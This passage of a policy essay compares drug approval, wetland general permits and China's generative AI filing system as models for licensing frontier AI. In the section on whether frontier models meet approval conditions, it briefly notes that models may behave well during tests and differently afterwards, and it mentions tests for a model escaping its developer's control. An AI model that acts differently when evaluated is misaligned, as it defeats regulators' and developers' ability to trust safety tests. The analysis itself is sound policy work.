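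The most famous case under the 1938 law concerned thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, found the safety evidence inadequate and repeatedly told the American applicant that its file was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period each time. The application was still pending in late 1961, when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. The case shows that an expert reviewer can keep a dangerous drug off the market, but Kelsey did so under a notification law, and a less stubborn official might not have kept restarting the review period.

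After newspapers reported the story in 1962, Congress reversed the default so that nobody could sell a new drug until the FDA approved it. Manufacturers had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The new test was "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, as quoted in the Fourth Circuit's *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972).

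The FDA also had to re-examine the drugs it had cleared on safety alone since 1938. In 1966, it hired the National Academy of Sciences to assess 4,000 of them. By 1984, the agency had dealt with 3,443 products and judged 1,051 of them ineffective. Doctors had prescribed some of these for decades, and that experience had not been enough to show that they didn't work.

### How approval works now

A new drug passes through five stages:

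1. **Trials.** After laboratory and animal tests, the company gets FDA clearance to test the drug in people. Small trials look for basic toxicity, and larger ones measure safety and effectiveness in patients.
2. **Filing.** The company submits a dossier. Under the eCFR's *Filing an NDA and receiving an ANDA*, a federal regulation, the FDA has 60 days to decide whether it is complete enough to review.
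3. **Review.** The law sets a limit of 180 days, which the company can agree to extend. In practice the FDA aims to decide within ten months of accepting the application, or six for a drug that may improve on existing treatments for a serious disease. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA's Drug Review Process* (2026) reports that fees from applicants supply over half of the review budget.
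4. **Decision.** The agency approves the drug for stated uses or sends a letter listing its faults. An applicant can repair the faults or ask for a hearing, and can challenge a final refusal in a federal appeals court.
5. **Follow-up.** Manufacturers report side effects, and the FDA may require more studies. It can withdraw an approval after notice and a chance for a hearing, or suspend it at once if the drug is an immediate danger, as OpenJurist's copy of *Pfizer Inc v. Richardson* explains.

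The best argument for this system is that it produces evidence that would not otherwise exist. New York's comptroller could value the bonds a free bank deposited by looking up their market price, but finding out whether a new molecule damages the liver takes an experiment and someone trained to interpret the result.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's veto over what the company does next. They argue that each part strengthens the other. Companies test more because the regulator is harder to satisfy than their own managers, and they have reason to keep its trust because the newest drugs are the most profitable and each will need approval. Most of the cost comes from the trials rather than the agency's decision.

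### Bribes, delays and mistakes

A published test and expert staff did not prevent bribery at the FDA. After Congress made it easier in 1984 to sell copies of off-patent drugs, companies had a financial incentive to get their applications reviewed early, because the first to win approval for a copy could earn much more than later ones. The manufacturer Mylan suspected officials of favouring its rivals, so it hired private detectives and took their findings to a congressional subcommittee in 1988. Several FDA employees later pleaded guilty to taking illegal payments or gifts from generic drug companies. Investigators also found faked data. Vitarine had passed a test of whether its copy matched a brand-name drug by submitting the brand-name drug instead of its copy.

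The FDA began inspecting factories and checking records before it approved applications. In 1992, Congress passed a law to bar people and companies convicted of such crimes from taking part in later drug applications. This response was much firmer than that of the New York Senate, which punished only its doorkeeper in 1824. The bribes had mainly sped up reviews. The statutory test did little to prevent this because officials still had some freedom to choose whose file to read first.

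It is harder to measure whether approval causes more deaths than it prevents. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without noticeably improving the ones that reached patients. Critics replied that the number had started falling before 1962 and had fallen in other countries too. The FDA's later finding that so many older drugs did not work also weakens Peltzman's claim that there was little to gain from the law.

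Congress introduced application fees and review deadlines in 1992 to reduce delay. Tomas Philipson and three co-authors estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had caused the loss of at most 56,000 years. Also in 2008, Carpenter and two medical researchers found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed this using the agency's own data.

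One wrong approval can do great harm. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA safety officer, and his colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

The 2008 estimates compare faster drug reviews with slower ones, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if drugs didn't need approval. They suggest that a regulator can often save lives by deciding sooner, as long as it still carries out the review.

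### The priority vouchers

In June 2025, FDA commissioner Marty Makary started a programme to test how much sooner the agency could make decisions on drugs. Companies with a "national priority voucher" could expect a decision in one or two months. A drug qualified if it served at least one of five priorities, including unmet medical needs, moving manufacturing to the United States and affordability. Makary estimated that a voucher could be worth more than $100 million.

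The selection process was opaque. Perrone (2026) reported in *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* that companies could apply with a 350-word statement, and that senior officials also offered vouchers to companies that hadn't applied. Several vouchers accompanied White House deals in which manufacturers cut their prices. When Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk agreed to charge less for obesity drugs, FDA staff had to rush to vet both companies' vouchers in time for the president's news conference.

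Perrone's sources also described pressure on the review. Eli Lilly wanted to cut the usual 60-day check for completeness to one week, and the agency settled on two weeks. When reviewers said chemical data seemed to be missing, a senior official reportedly told them they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. Two senior officials declined to sign approvals because they doubted the programme was legal.

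According to Perrone, a committee of senior leaders voted on approvals and staff reviewers had no vote. But BioSpace's *FDA's Commissioner's Priority Voucher Program 'Shrouded in Secrecy,' Democratic Rep Says* reports that FDA officials told employees the agency's reviewers and scientists still made the final decision.

Defenders could point to the 12 of 22 drugs with vouchers that the FDA had approved by November 2026, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). One was the first gene therapy for inherited deafness. Dan Troy, formerly the agency's top lawyer, thought the commissioner had broad legal discretion to reorganise reviews. Reviewers could still delay drugs, and they delayed two over concerns that included a patient's death.

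The price deals resemble the open bargaining over the Bank of America's charter in 1812. The vouchers brought that kind of bargaining into an expert agency, though the statutory test did not change. Lower drug prices benefit the public, but the size of a discount does not affect how quickly scientists can judge a drug's safety. There is no public evidence that anyone paid a bribe for a voucher, or that the programme approved a drug that should have failed.

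Congress never authorised the programme, and Troy predicted that a later administration could easily end it, but it may have ended before then. McGovern cites a November 2026 Reuters report that the FDA had shelved the vouchers and that career scientists were again controlling review times. The health department says the pilot is still running, but the FDA has awarded no new vouchers since Makary left in May.

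### General rules for ordinary medicines

The FDA regulates some medicines by class instead of approving each product. In 1972, it began reviewing non-prescription drugs in classes, such as antacids or sunscreens, and writing a "monograph" for each class. A monograph lists the permitted active ingredients, doses, uses and warnings. A company that follows it can register its factory, list its product and start selling without asking for approval.

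This suits a market with hundreds of thousands of products made from a much smaller number of familiar ingredients. It also leaves officials few chances to favour one company over another.

Monographs are slow to change. In 1978, the FDA proposed excluding the antibacterial chemical triclosan from the ingredients allowed in soaps, but it did not ban triclosan from consumer washes until 2016. Companies could keep selling it in the meantime. Congress tried to speed up the system in 2020 by letting the agency change monographs through orders instead of full rulemaking.

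A new molecule normally needs individual approval because nobody knows enough about it to write a general rule. A government could apply the same logic to AI by reviewing each model that was more capable than any before it, and publishing standard conditions for models that only matched ones already in wide use. It would need a reliable way to compare models, and would have to be willing to move models out of individual review as they became familiar.

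### Proposals for AI

The idea of an FDA for AI drew wide attention in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that an agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. At the same hearing, the researcher Gary Marcus proposed an "FDA-like regulatory regime" to weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale releases. Microsoft and the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, also called for licensing that year. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that included licences for advanced models. Libertarian writers quickly opposed the idea, and Congress did not adopt it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required some developers to report test results but not to wait for approval.

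Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025 with a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would cover any AI system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, though the Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, subject to approval by Congress. The Department of Energy would run a testing programme, and every developer of a covered system would have to take part and supply whatever the programme needed, which could include the model's code, training data and weights.

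A developer that failed to participate could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million for each day of the violation. The duty to participate would begin when a company takes steps to start a training run, so officials could examine a model that its developer never sold. This partly answers Helen Toner's concern that a check at release misses dangerous internal uses.

The bill does not require a model to pass any test, though news reports often described it as an approval system. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), for example, referred to fines for operating without government clearance. Under the bill, a developer that cooperated could release a model even if the government's testers had found it dangerous. The department would give the developer a report on the risks. Within 360 days, the department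 would also have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, possibly including licences. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill is therefore closer to compulsory testing than to drug approval. But it doesn't say when a developer has done enough to count as participating, or how quickly the department must finish its tests. Officials could use that vagueness to delay a release, even without a formal power to refuse one.

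Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* raises two other problems. More efficient training could put a dangerous model below the threshold, and the bill has no standing system for reporting incidents after release. The lack of a reporting system would be surprising in a law inspired by drug regulation, which has relied on reports of side effects for decades. The bill was still a proposal in February 2026.

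### Do frontier models meet the conditions?

Carpenter and Ezell identify several conditions that make approval work for drugs, and doubt that frontier AI meets them yet.

The regulator needs a product it can define. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, so doctors can pool the experiences of thousands of patients. But developers and their customers can change an AI model's behaviour with further training or connect it to new tools. A regulator could approve one set of weights with its safeguards and require a new application for listed changes. That might work for a model that stays on the developer's computers, but not for one that others have downloaded.

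Drug approval is also hard to copy for general-purpose models because the FDA judges a drug for the uses on its label. It can accept severe side effects in a cancer treatment that it would never accept in a headache pill. A frontier model has no such list of uses, so an AI agency would have to weigh the benefits of nearly everything people might do with the model, or limit itself to a few intolerable dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

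The biggest obstacle to copying drug approval for AI is designing valid tests. Drug reviewers know most of the harms to look for, and trials are often large enough to estimate how common they are. AI testers may be unable to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, or even to imagine it in advance. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing to the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which never included a severe enough fall in house prices. Models may also learn to behave well during tests and differently afterwards.

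Poor tests would also weaken general rules that required every model to pass them. They would weaken reporting rules less, because those rules don't depend on anyone declaring a model safe.

Regulators must also be able to see when companies develop and release products. Unapproved medicines are hard to sell on a large scale because doctors and insurers would notice. Public releases of AI models are also easy to notice, and large training runs need data centres whose owners could report them. Secret development is a bigger problem for AI than for drugs, because a thief can copy an unreleased model, while a failed drug can sit on a shelf without harming anyone.

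Foreign developers could avoid an American approval system, much as companies avoided New Jersey's stricter laws by incorporating in Delaware. Drug regulation offers some reassurance. European standards were once looser than American ones, but Carpenter and Ezell report that Europe moved towards the American system. The FDA controls access to the huge American market wherever a drug's maker is based. An AI agency could do the same for models sold as a service, though it could do little about weights posted abroad.

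Finally, the agency must be able to do the work. It would have few companies to watch, but it would need access to systems that developers are reluctant to share. Even the FDA struggles with follow-up. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. Even an expert agency can also lose its expertise quickly. Perrone reports that a fifth of the staff in the FDA's drug centre left within about a year.

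Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and they suggest that regulators could learn what to test from lighter AI rules, such as registration and reporting. They admit that this gradual approach could fail if the worst harm comes before regulators have learned enough. Congress acted in 1938 after about 100 deaths, and an AI catastrophe might be much larger. This risk is the best reason to start requiring approval before the tests are good, but a regulator with weak tests will end up relying on its own judgement, which the statutory test was meant to limit.

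### Constitutional limits on licensing

An American licensing law would also have to survive First Amendment challenges. The First Amendment makes it hard for the government to require permission before someone speaks, a requirement lawyers call a prior restraint. AI developers could raise this objection more easily than drug companies can, because AI models produce text.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, because weights instruct a machine and nobody reads them as an argument. They think it also protects text that people create with a model, as an extension of those people's own speech. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of these points.

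If a court treated a model as speech, a licensing system would need clear standards, prompt decisions, court review, and a burden on the government to justify each refusal. Mark and Scher believe that approval regulation can provide these safeguards. But a direct copy of the drug law would not put the burden on the government, because the drug law makes applicants prove that their products are safe. A model licensing law might have to require officials to prove that a model was dangerous, which would be difficult with today's tests. Discretionary approval would also lack clear standards.

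Courts are more lenient when a rule ignores the content of speech. Requiring a test of whether a model tries to escape its developer's control looks like regulating conduct, but a test of whether it gives instructions for a biological weapon depends on what the text says. To require the second test, the government would have to show that the rule was narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher argue that it could, citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court let Congress ban training terrorist groups even in peaceful activities, without requiring proof of a planned attack on the United States. The comparison is imperfect because the ban covered only speech directed to those groups or coordinated with them, whereas a developer releases a model to everyone.

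Other precedents are more favourable to the government. Courts have upheld restrictions on software for simulating nuclear reactions and for making untraceable guns, mainly because of what the software could do. A licensing requirement based on dangerous capabilities would be more likely to survive a court challenge than one based on whether a model's answers were misleading or politically biased.

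A separate objection is that the executive branch may lack the authority to create such a system for AI without new legislation. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide a question of great economic or political importance. The FDA has that authority for drugs, but Mark and Scher find that no existing agency has it for AI models in general. They also doubt that a president could rely on the Defense Production Act, which Biden's order used, because it is meant to secure supplies for national defence rather than to restrict products.

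Even with a new statute, an agency might struggle to keep its standards current. By Mark and Scher's figures, White House review of a draft rule can take 90 days, public comment usually takes another 30 to 60, and review of the final rule can take 90 more. Together these steps can take up to eight months, not counting the time needed to write the rule and answer the comments. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI agency from the White House reviews, and note that it could waive the comment period too. An exempt agency could update its tests much faster, but developers and the public would have less chance to object before the new tests took effect.

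## General permits: both designs in one statute

Section 404 of the US Clean Water Act provides both individual and general permits for the same activity. Anyone putting dredged material or fill, such as soil or rock, into a river, lake or wetland covered by the Act needs authorisation from the Army Corps of Engineers. Large or unusual projects need their own permits. For many small, routine projects, the Corps has given permission in advance to everyone who meets its conditions. The FDA also uses both designs, but it uses monographs only for non-prescription medicines. Under section 404, the same district office handles both tracks and can move a project from the general track to the individual one.

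### The two tracks

Someone who needs an individual permit applies to one of the Corps' 39 district offices. The office asks for public comment, considers whether the project is in the public interest, and prepares environmental documents to support its decision.

The Corps has also issued nationwide permits since 1977, each authorising a class of activity across the country. The statute allows this only if the activities are similar in nature and do minimal environmental harm, both separately and in total. The Corps must give public notice before issuing one, and each permit can last no more than five years.

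Some of these permits cover very minor work. One lets a person install a single non-commercial mooring buoy. Another covers survey work, such as digging exploratory trenches, on up to a tenth of an acre. It requires no notice to the Corps, according to the EPA's *Proposed 2026 NWP Summary Chart* (2025). Several permits for larger projects, such as houses and shops, are limited to half an acre.

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Reissuance and Modification of Nationwide Permits* (2026) compares the two tracks:

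| | Nationwide permit | Individual permit |
|---|---|---|
| What it authorises | A class of activity | One project |
| Public comment | When the Corps issues the permit | On each project |
| Average processing time, fiscal year 2024 | 55 days, if the builder files a notice | 253 days |
| Applicant's cost, in 2024 dollars | $5,289 to $17,631 | $21,157 to $42,314, for up to three acres of wetland |

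These differences overstate what the general track saves, because projects that need individual permits are usually bigger and would take longer to review under any system. The cost figures come from a 2001 study that the Corps has adjusted for inflation. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small businesses within the federal government, describes nationwide permits as four times cheaper. That is true at the low end of the two cost ranges, but at the high end they are 2.4 times cheaper.

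Builders use nationwide permits about 55,000 times a year. In a more detailed estimate, the Corps expects about 21,700 notices a year and another 31,700 projects that don't require one, so nearly six in ten projects have no processing time.

### Notice, conditions and transfer

Suppose a company wants to fill a third of an acre of wetland to build a warehouse. It sends the district office a notice, which the Corps estimates takes about 11 hours to prepare. The district engineer can confirm that the nationwide permit for commercial buildings covers the warehouse, add conditions, or require an individual permit. If the engineer does not reply within 45 days of receiving a complete notice, the company can usually start building.

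The engineer might forbid work during certain months, or make the company restore wetland elsewhere to compensate for what it fills. These conditions can only make the permit stricter. Some nationwide permits let an engineer waive a particular limit, but only after determining in writing that the harm would still be minimal.

Silence does not count as approval if the company has asked for a waiver, or if the project might affect an endangered species or a historic site. These exceptions probably explain why the average notice takes longer than 45 days.

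Engineers can move a project to the individual track if they expect more than minimal harm, or if they have sufficient concerns about "any other factor of the public interest". The second ground is vague enough to bring back much of the discretion that a general permit removes. However, the Corps tells engineers to explain their reasons, and a company that loses the general permit gets a full review rather than a refusal.

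The slower track also gives builders a reason to do less damage. A company planning to fill six-tenths of an acre could save about 200 days by redesigning its project to fill no more than half an acre. The Corps presents this incentive as one of the programme's main benefits for wetlands. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because companies don't file the plans they abandon.

### The 2026 permits

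The current nationwide permits took effect on March 15, 2026, and expire on March 15, 2031. The Corps reissued 56 of the previous 57, most of them unchanged. It dropped the one for fish farming and added one for work that helps fish move past obstacles. It also named AI data centres as an example of the commercial buildings a nationwide permit can cover, though it doesn't expect this to increase the number of authorisations. The Corps expects its changes together to move only 123 projects a year from the individual track to the general one.

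The Corps must reconsider every nationwide permit at least once every five years, because the permits expire. In Massachusetts in 1812, politicians could use expiring charters to threaten their opponents' banks. A nationwide permit expires for all its users at once, so letting it lapse would be a clumsy way to punish one company, although it could still hurt a whole industry.

Expiry also causes trouble for builders with work under way. If they started work or signed a contract to start before the old permits expired, they have one year to finish. Otherwise, they must qualify under the new terms. Home builders told the SBA Office of Advocacy that they sometimes cannot begin construction until a permit's final years. The office wants five years of coverage from the start of construction, but the Corps has kept the one-year limit, which it says has worked since 1991.

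The office also wants the Corps to consider a nationwide permit first for every project, and to reconsider the half-acre limits, which do not appear in the statute. In January the Corps refused to raise them, noting that districts can issue regional permits with higher limits where that would be safe. But in March it asked the public how to remove unnecessary reviews. The law firm Bracewell (2026) points out that new rules could come before 2031.

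Many builders avoid both tracks because the Act does not cover the land they want to fill, so the definition of a protected wetland matters more for their projects than the design of the permits. *The 'time-consuming' permits dozens of data centers are skipping* (Willson, 2026) reports that a court ruling narrowing the Act has sped up permitting for new data centres. *Federal Water Tap, September 8, 2026* (Walton, 2026) reports that the Corps and the Environmental Protection Agency proposed narrower definitions of their own in September.

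### When a general permit suits an activity

Biber and Ruhl base their advice on the two conditions in section 404, that the activities in a class are similar and that they do little harm. They argue that individual review is worthwhile only if the agency can use what it learns to reduce the harm or increase the benefit. A mooring buoy does about the same small harm wherever someone installs it, so the Corps would learn very little from studying each one. Filling several acres of marsh might do little damage in one place and destroy a fishery in another, so the Corps needs to know about the site.

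An agency needs experts to study a whole class of activity before it issues a general permit, and it has to defend their findings in public and perhaps in court. With individual permits, it does most of this work later, as each application arrives. A general permit is easier to justify when the agency already understands the harm, or when another regulator has reviewed the activity. The Corps has a nationwide permit for offshore oil and gas structures partly because another federal agency already assesses their environmental effects.

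Biber and Ruhl would start from the level of harm and the variety of cases, then adjust for seven other considerations. An agency should lean towards general permits if individual review would:

- keep out small businesses
- produce little new information
- not help it set better terms for each case
- provoke enough political resistance to undermine the programme
- make enforcement no easier, or cost too much for the enforcement it allows
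- add public participation that is unnecessary or impractical
- overburden officials or applicants

*The Permit Power Revisited* warns that a single factor, especially political resistance, is not enough reason to move towards general permits. A general permit can make regulation acceptable to people who would never tolerate individual review. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) mentions the paper's suggestion that such permits might cover carbon emissions from individual cars. But an industry can also use its political strength to get a general permit that lowers the standard it has to meet. Benn and Fewell (2016), in *Comment on The Permit Power Revisited*, welcome a shift towards general permits but expect individual ones to remain the best tool for highly individual cases.

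### Weak checks and small harms that add up

Critics complain that the Corps cannot check projects it does not know about. Some wanted builders to file a notice for every use of a nationwide permit, and one asked the Corps to audit a sample each year and publish the results. The Corps replied that the statute does not require it to track every use, and that its districts inspect a proportion of authorised projects. Builders who receive a confirmation letter must also certify that they followed its terms. These checks are reasonable for builders who file notices, but much weaker for the majority, who don't have to file one. The Corps can also authorise work that a builder has already done without permission, which Biber and Ruhl say can weaken deterrence.

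The public also has few chances to object. The Corps allowed 30 days for comments on the 2026 permits, and defended the short period by saying it was proposing only modest changes. It received around 200 letters and declined to hold a hearing. At the current rate, builders will use these permits about 275,000 times before they expire, and the Corps does not have to invite comments on any of those projects.

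The most serious criticism is that many small permissions can add up to a large loss. In July 2026, environmental groups sued the Corps over its nationwide permit for oil and gas pipelines. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Army Corps Sued Again For Failing to Protect Waterways, Endangered Wildlife* (2026) cites the Corps' estimate that companies will use this permit 18,500 times in five years and directly affect about 1,500 acres of water and wetland. That averages about 0.08 acres per use, but a company can use the permit separately at each distant water crossing, so a long pipeline can qualify as a series of small projects.

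The Corps says it considers cumulative harm at three levels. Its headquarters estimates the national effect before issuing a permit, regional officials do the same for their area, and district engineers consider it again when they review a notice. Regional officials can suspend a permit in an area where harm is building up. Critics object that the national analysis assumes engineers will later impose conditions that reduce the harm. The Corps answers that an analysis done before anyone uses a permit has to be a prediction, and that it relies on records of past use.

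The regional check is probably the most important, since 1,500 acres is a tiny share of the country's wetlands but could be a serious loss in one river basin. Missing notices also weaken this check the most, because officials may not know how much building has taken place.

The pipeline lawsuit also concerns endangered species. In 2020, a federal court in Montana held that the Corps had broken the law by issuing an earlier version of the permit without consulting the government's wildlife agencies. The Corps maintains that issuing the permits cannot harm any protected species, because builders must file a notice and wait for an answer if their project might affect one, but this protection depends on the builder recognising the risk.

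Some critics think the classes are too broad for one set of conditions. An earlier permit, number 26, had this problem, and the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (1996) acknowledged concerns about how much damage it allowed. The Corps later replaced the permit with ones for specific activities, most of them limited to half an acre. But it still interprets "similar in nature" broadly, and in 2021 it dropped a separate limit of 300 feet of stream bed from ten permits. With only the half-acre limit, a builder could fill more than 4,000 feet of a stream five feet wide. The Corps says area is a more consistent measure than length, and that engineers review notices for these projects and can add conditions.

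### Applying the criteria to frontier models

By Biber and Ruhl's criteria, a new frontier model belongs on the individual track, because the possible harm is large, officials could learn something new from each review, and few companies would apply. The choice is less clear because tests are immature, which makes it hard to write sound general conditions but also hard for a reviewer to set better terms for a particular model. Developers also release many similar minor updates, which a general permit could cover. The developer would notify the agency and repeat a standard set of tests, and the agency could move a worrying update to individual review. As with pipeline crossings, though, a series of small changes could add up to a big one. The agency could guard against this by comparing each update with the last model it reviewed individually, rather than with the previous version. It should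 also not treat its own silence as approval when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, since nobody could recall them afterwards.

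## China's registration of generative AI services

China has cleared generative AI services one at a time since 2023, longer than any other country. By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed the process, according to an announcement by the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The CAC's local offices had also registered 955 applications that run on a model the CAC had already cleared. Like the Corps of Engineers, the CAC runs an individual track and a lighter one side by side, but unlike the Corps, it built much of its individual track without a clear legal basis.

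### How filing turned into approval

The CAC and six other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (English text in AGORA, 2023) in July 2023. The measures cover any service that generates text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Companies and universities that develop or use a model without offering it to the public are exempt. A developer can therefore train a frontier model and use it internally without clearance, a gap that worried Helen Toner.

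Under Article 17, a service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The rules define neither phrase. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) reports that, in practice, officials apply the article to all public-facing AI services, including foreign ones.

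On paper, Article 17 resembles a registration requirement. It borrows its filing procedure from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose the posts and videos that users see. Those rules gave companies ten working days after launch to file. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes a second, much harder process that the CAC added for generative AI. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through this process in 2024. One of them explained that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

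A company usually begins with the old algorithm filing, an online step that is mostly a formality. For a public-facing generative product, it then sends the provincial CAC office a safety self-assessment, its user agreement, its data-labelling rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives officials accounts to try the model. If the officials dislike the answers, the company retrains the model and they test it again. The provincial office then passes the file to the national CAC, which publishes the service's filing number, according to the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether provincial offices did the testing themselves, and some said the CAC had outsourced it to other institutions.

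A company that skips these steps risks a forced takedown, fines and, in extreme cases, prosecution. Some app stores refuse new apps that lack an algorithm registration number, so private firms help enforce the rules, much as commercial buyers would in the scheme Hadfield and her co-authors proposed.

Scholars disagree about whether to call this licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who said many firms only had to register their security assessments with a local office. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued officials had turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Sheehan's reading fits the later evidence better. Pi and colleagues call the system "pre-market approval" and note that the consultations and testing have no explicit legal basis. Biber and Ruhl had warned that an agency can gradually turn a form into a review,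 and the CAC did so within about a year.

### The published test

At first, companies had to guess what officials wanted. ChinaTalk's *How Tight AI Regs Hurt Chinese Firms* describes an employee at a software company who found that regulators themselves were unclear about what they wanted. An employee at another firm spoke to regulators almost three times a week.

A national standards committee published a detailed technical document in February 2024 and later developed it into a national standard, which took effect on November 1, 2025. An English translation, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), lists 31 risks. Eight concern political and other prohibited content, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations, harm to individuals' rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.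 The main tests are:

| Test | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample of any size | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
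| The model's answers | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software, from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% free of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

Companies must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week. They update the question banks every month.

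The last test stops developers from passing by making a model refuse political questions. Its questions have to cover subjects such as China's political system, history and heroes, and the model must answer them acceptably. A specialised model can refuse questions outside its field.

The 90 percent pass mark is lenient, since a model could give 100 bad answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. Only 50 of the minimum 2,000 questions in the bank have to cover promoting terrorism, so a model could fail all of those and pass if it did well on the rest. That might be tolerable in a test for stereotypes, but not in a test for help with biological weapons, where a single useful answer could be dangerous.

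Companies write their own question banks, so they could train a model to pass them. Officials guard against this by asking the model their own questions. These questions are not public, so a company that meets every published threshold still cannot be sure of clearance. Developers seem to prepare for more than the standard requires. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* cites a Wall Street Journal report that they test models on 20,000 to 70,000 questions, although the standard requires only 3,000 across its three question banks.

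Many of the companies that have to pass the test helped write it, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax. Universities and state institutes also took part. The companies' engineers knew which checks were practical, but new companies must meet requirements that their largest competitors helped write. Applicants can at least read the test, whereas the benchmark for the American pre-release review is classified.

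### The lighter track

An application that directly calls a cleared model, for example through an API, needs only registration with a local CAC office. If a travel company adds a chatbot that sends customers' questions to a model Alibaba has already filed, the company registers the chatbot and displays the model's name and its filing or registration number where users can see them. Pi and colleagues describe registration as mainly record-keeping, without a substantive review beforehand.

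The logic is the same as for a general permit that relies on another regulator's work. Officials have already examined the model, so they would learn less from examining every product built on it. This reasoning is weaker when an application changes how the model behaves, through hidden instructions or by connecting it to other software.

Which track applies seems to depend on whether the company has altered the model. When a ChinaTalk writer posed as a student start-up that had fine-tuned one of Alibaba's models, agents who prepare applications quoted prices for a full filing, though the agents had a financial reason to recommend the longer process.

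Updates to a cleared model also get lighter treatment. Under the standard, companies should repeat their own safety assessment after an important update. They must also report changes to their filed information within ten working days. The CAC published only one such change for September and October 2026, so most updates probably go ahead without a new review.

### Volume, delay and cost

The number of cleared services has grown quickly:

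| By the end of | Cleared services | Registered applications |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The first two counts of cleared services come from Cui (2025), in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*. The 2025 totals come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and subtracting that year's registrations gives the 105. In the first ten months of 2026, registrations (520) overtook full filings (497), so the lighter track now handles slightly more than half of new entries. (The older algorithm registry is much longer, with 5,822 entries by November 2025, but getting onto it is far easier.)

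Growth has not made the process faster. A 2023 news report put it at two to three months. Agents ChinaTalk contacted more recently said two to five months, and a company that has to start again might wait a year. If, as Dean Ball argues, a new model earns high margins only briefly, even a five-month wait would be expensive. Bit Wise suggests that some developers may respond by launching abroad first.

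Agents charge ¥15,000 to ¥80,000 (about $2,000 to $11,000) to prepare a filing. This fee is trivial for Alibaba but not for a team of five students, who must meet the same requirements. The safety report alone is more than 100 pages long. Many cities subsidize companies that complete a filing, and Shenzhen offers up to ¥1 million for each registered algorithm.

Clearance is far less scarce than a New York bank charter. The CAC has published no limit on how many services it will clear, so clearance brings no monopoly profits to share with officials. Neither Bit Wise's lawyers nor ChinaTalk's agents mention bribes. The agents do claim to know how reviewers think and how to shorten the exchanges with them. Time is valuable to companies, and the American generic drug scandal also began with companies that wanted officials to read their files sooner.

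### Refusals and unpublished reasons

The CAC publishes only successful filings, so nobody outside the government knows how often it turns services down. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it is not really possible to fail, since a company whose model falls short adjusts it and tries again. But the agents offered refunds if the CAC ultimately rejected a filing. In May 2024, the Chinese news site 36kr estimated that about 45 percent of the country's 305 models had filed successfully. This is not an approval rate, because academic institutions had built 60 of the models and may never have meant to offer them to the public.

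A process without formal refusals can be easier on applicants, who get repeated chances to fix a fault. But a company that is still waiting has no reasoned decision to contest.

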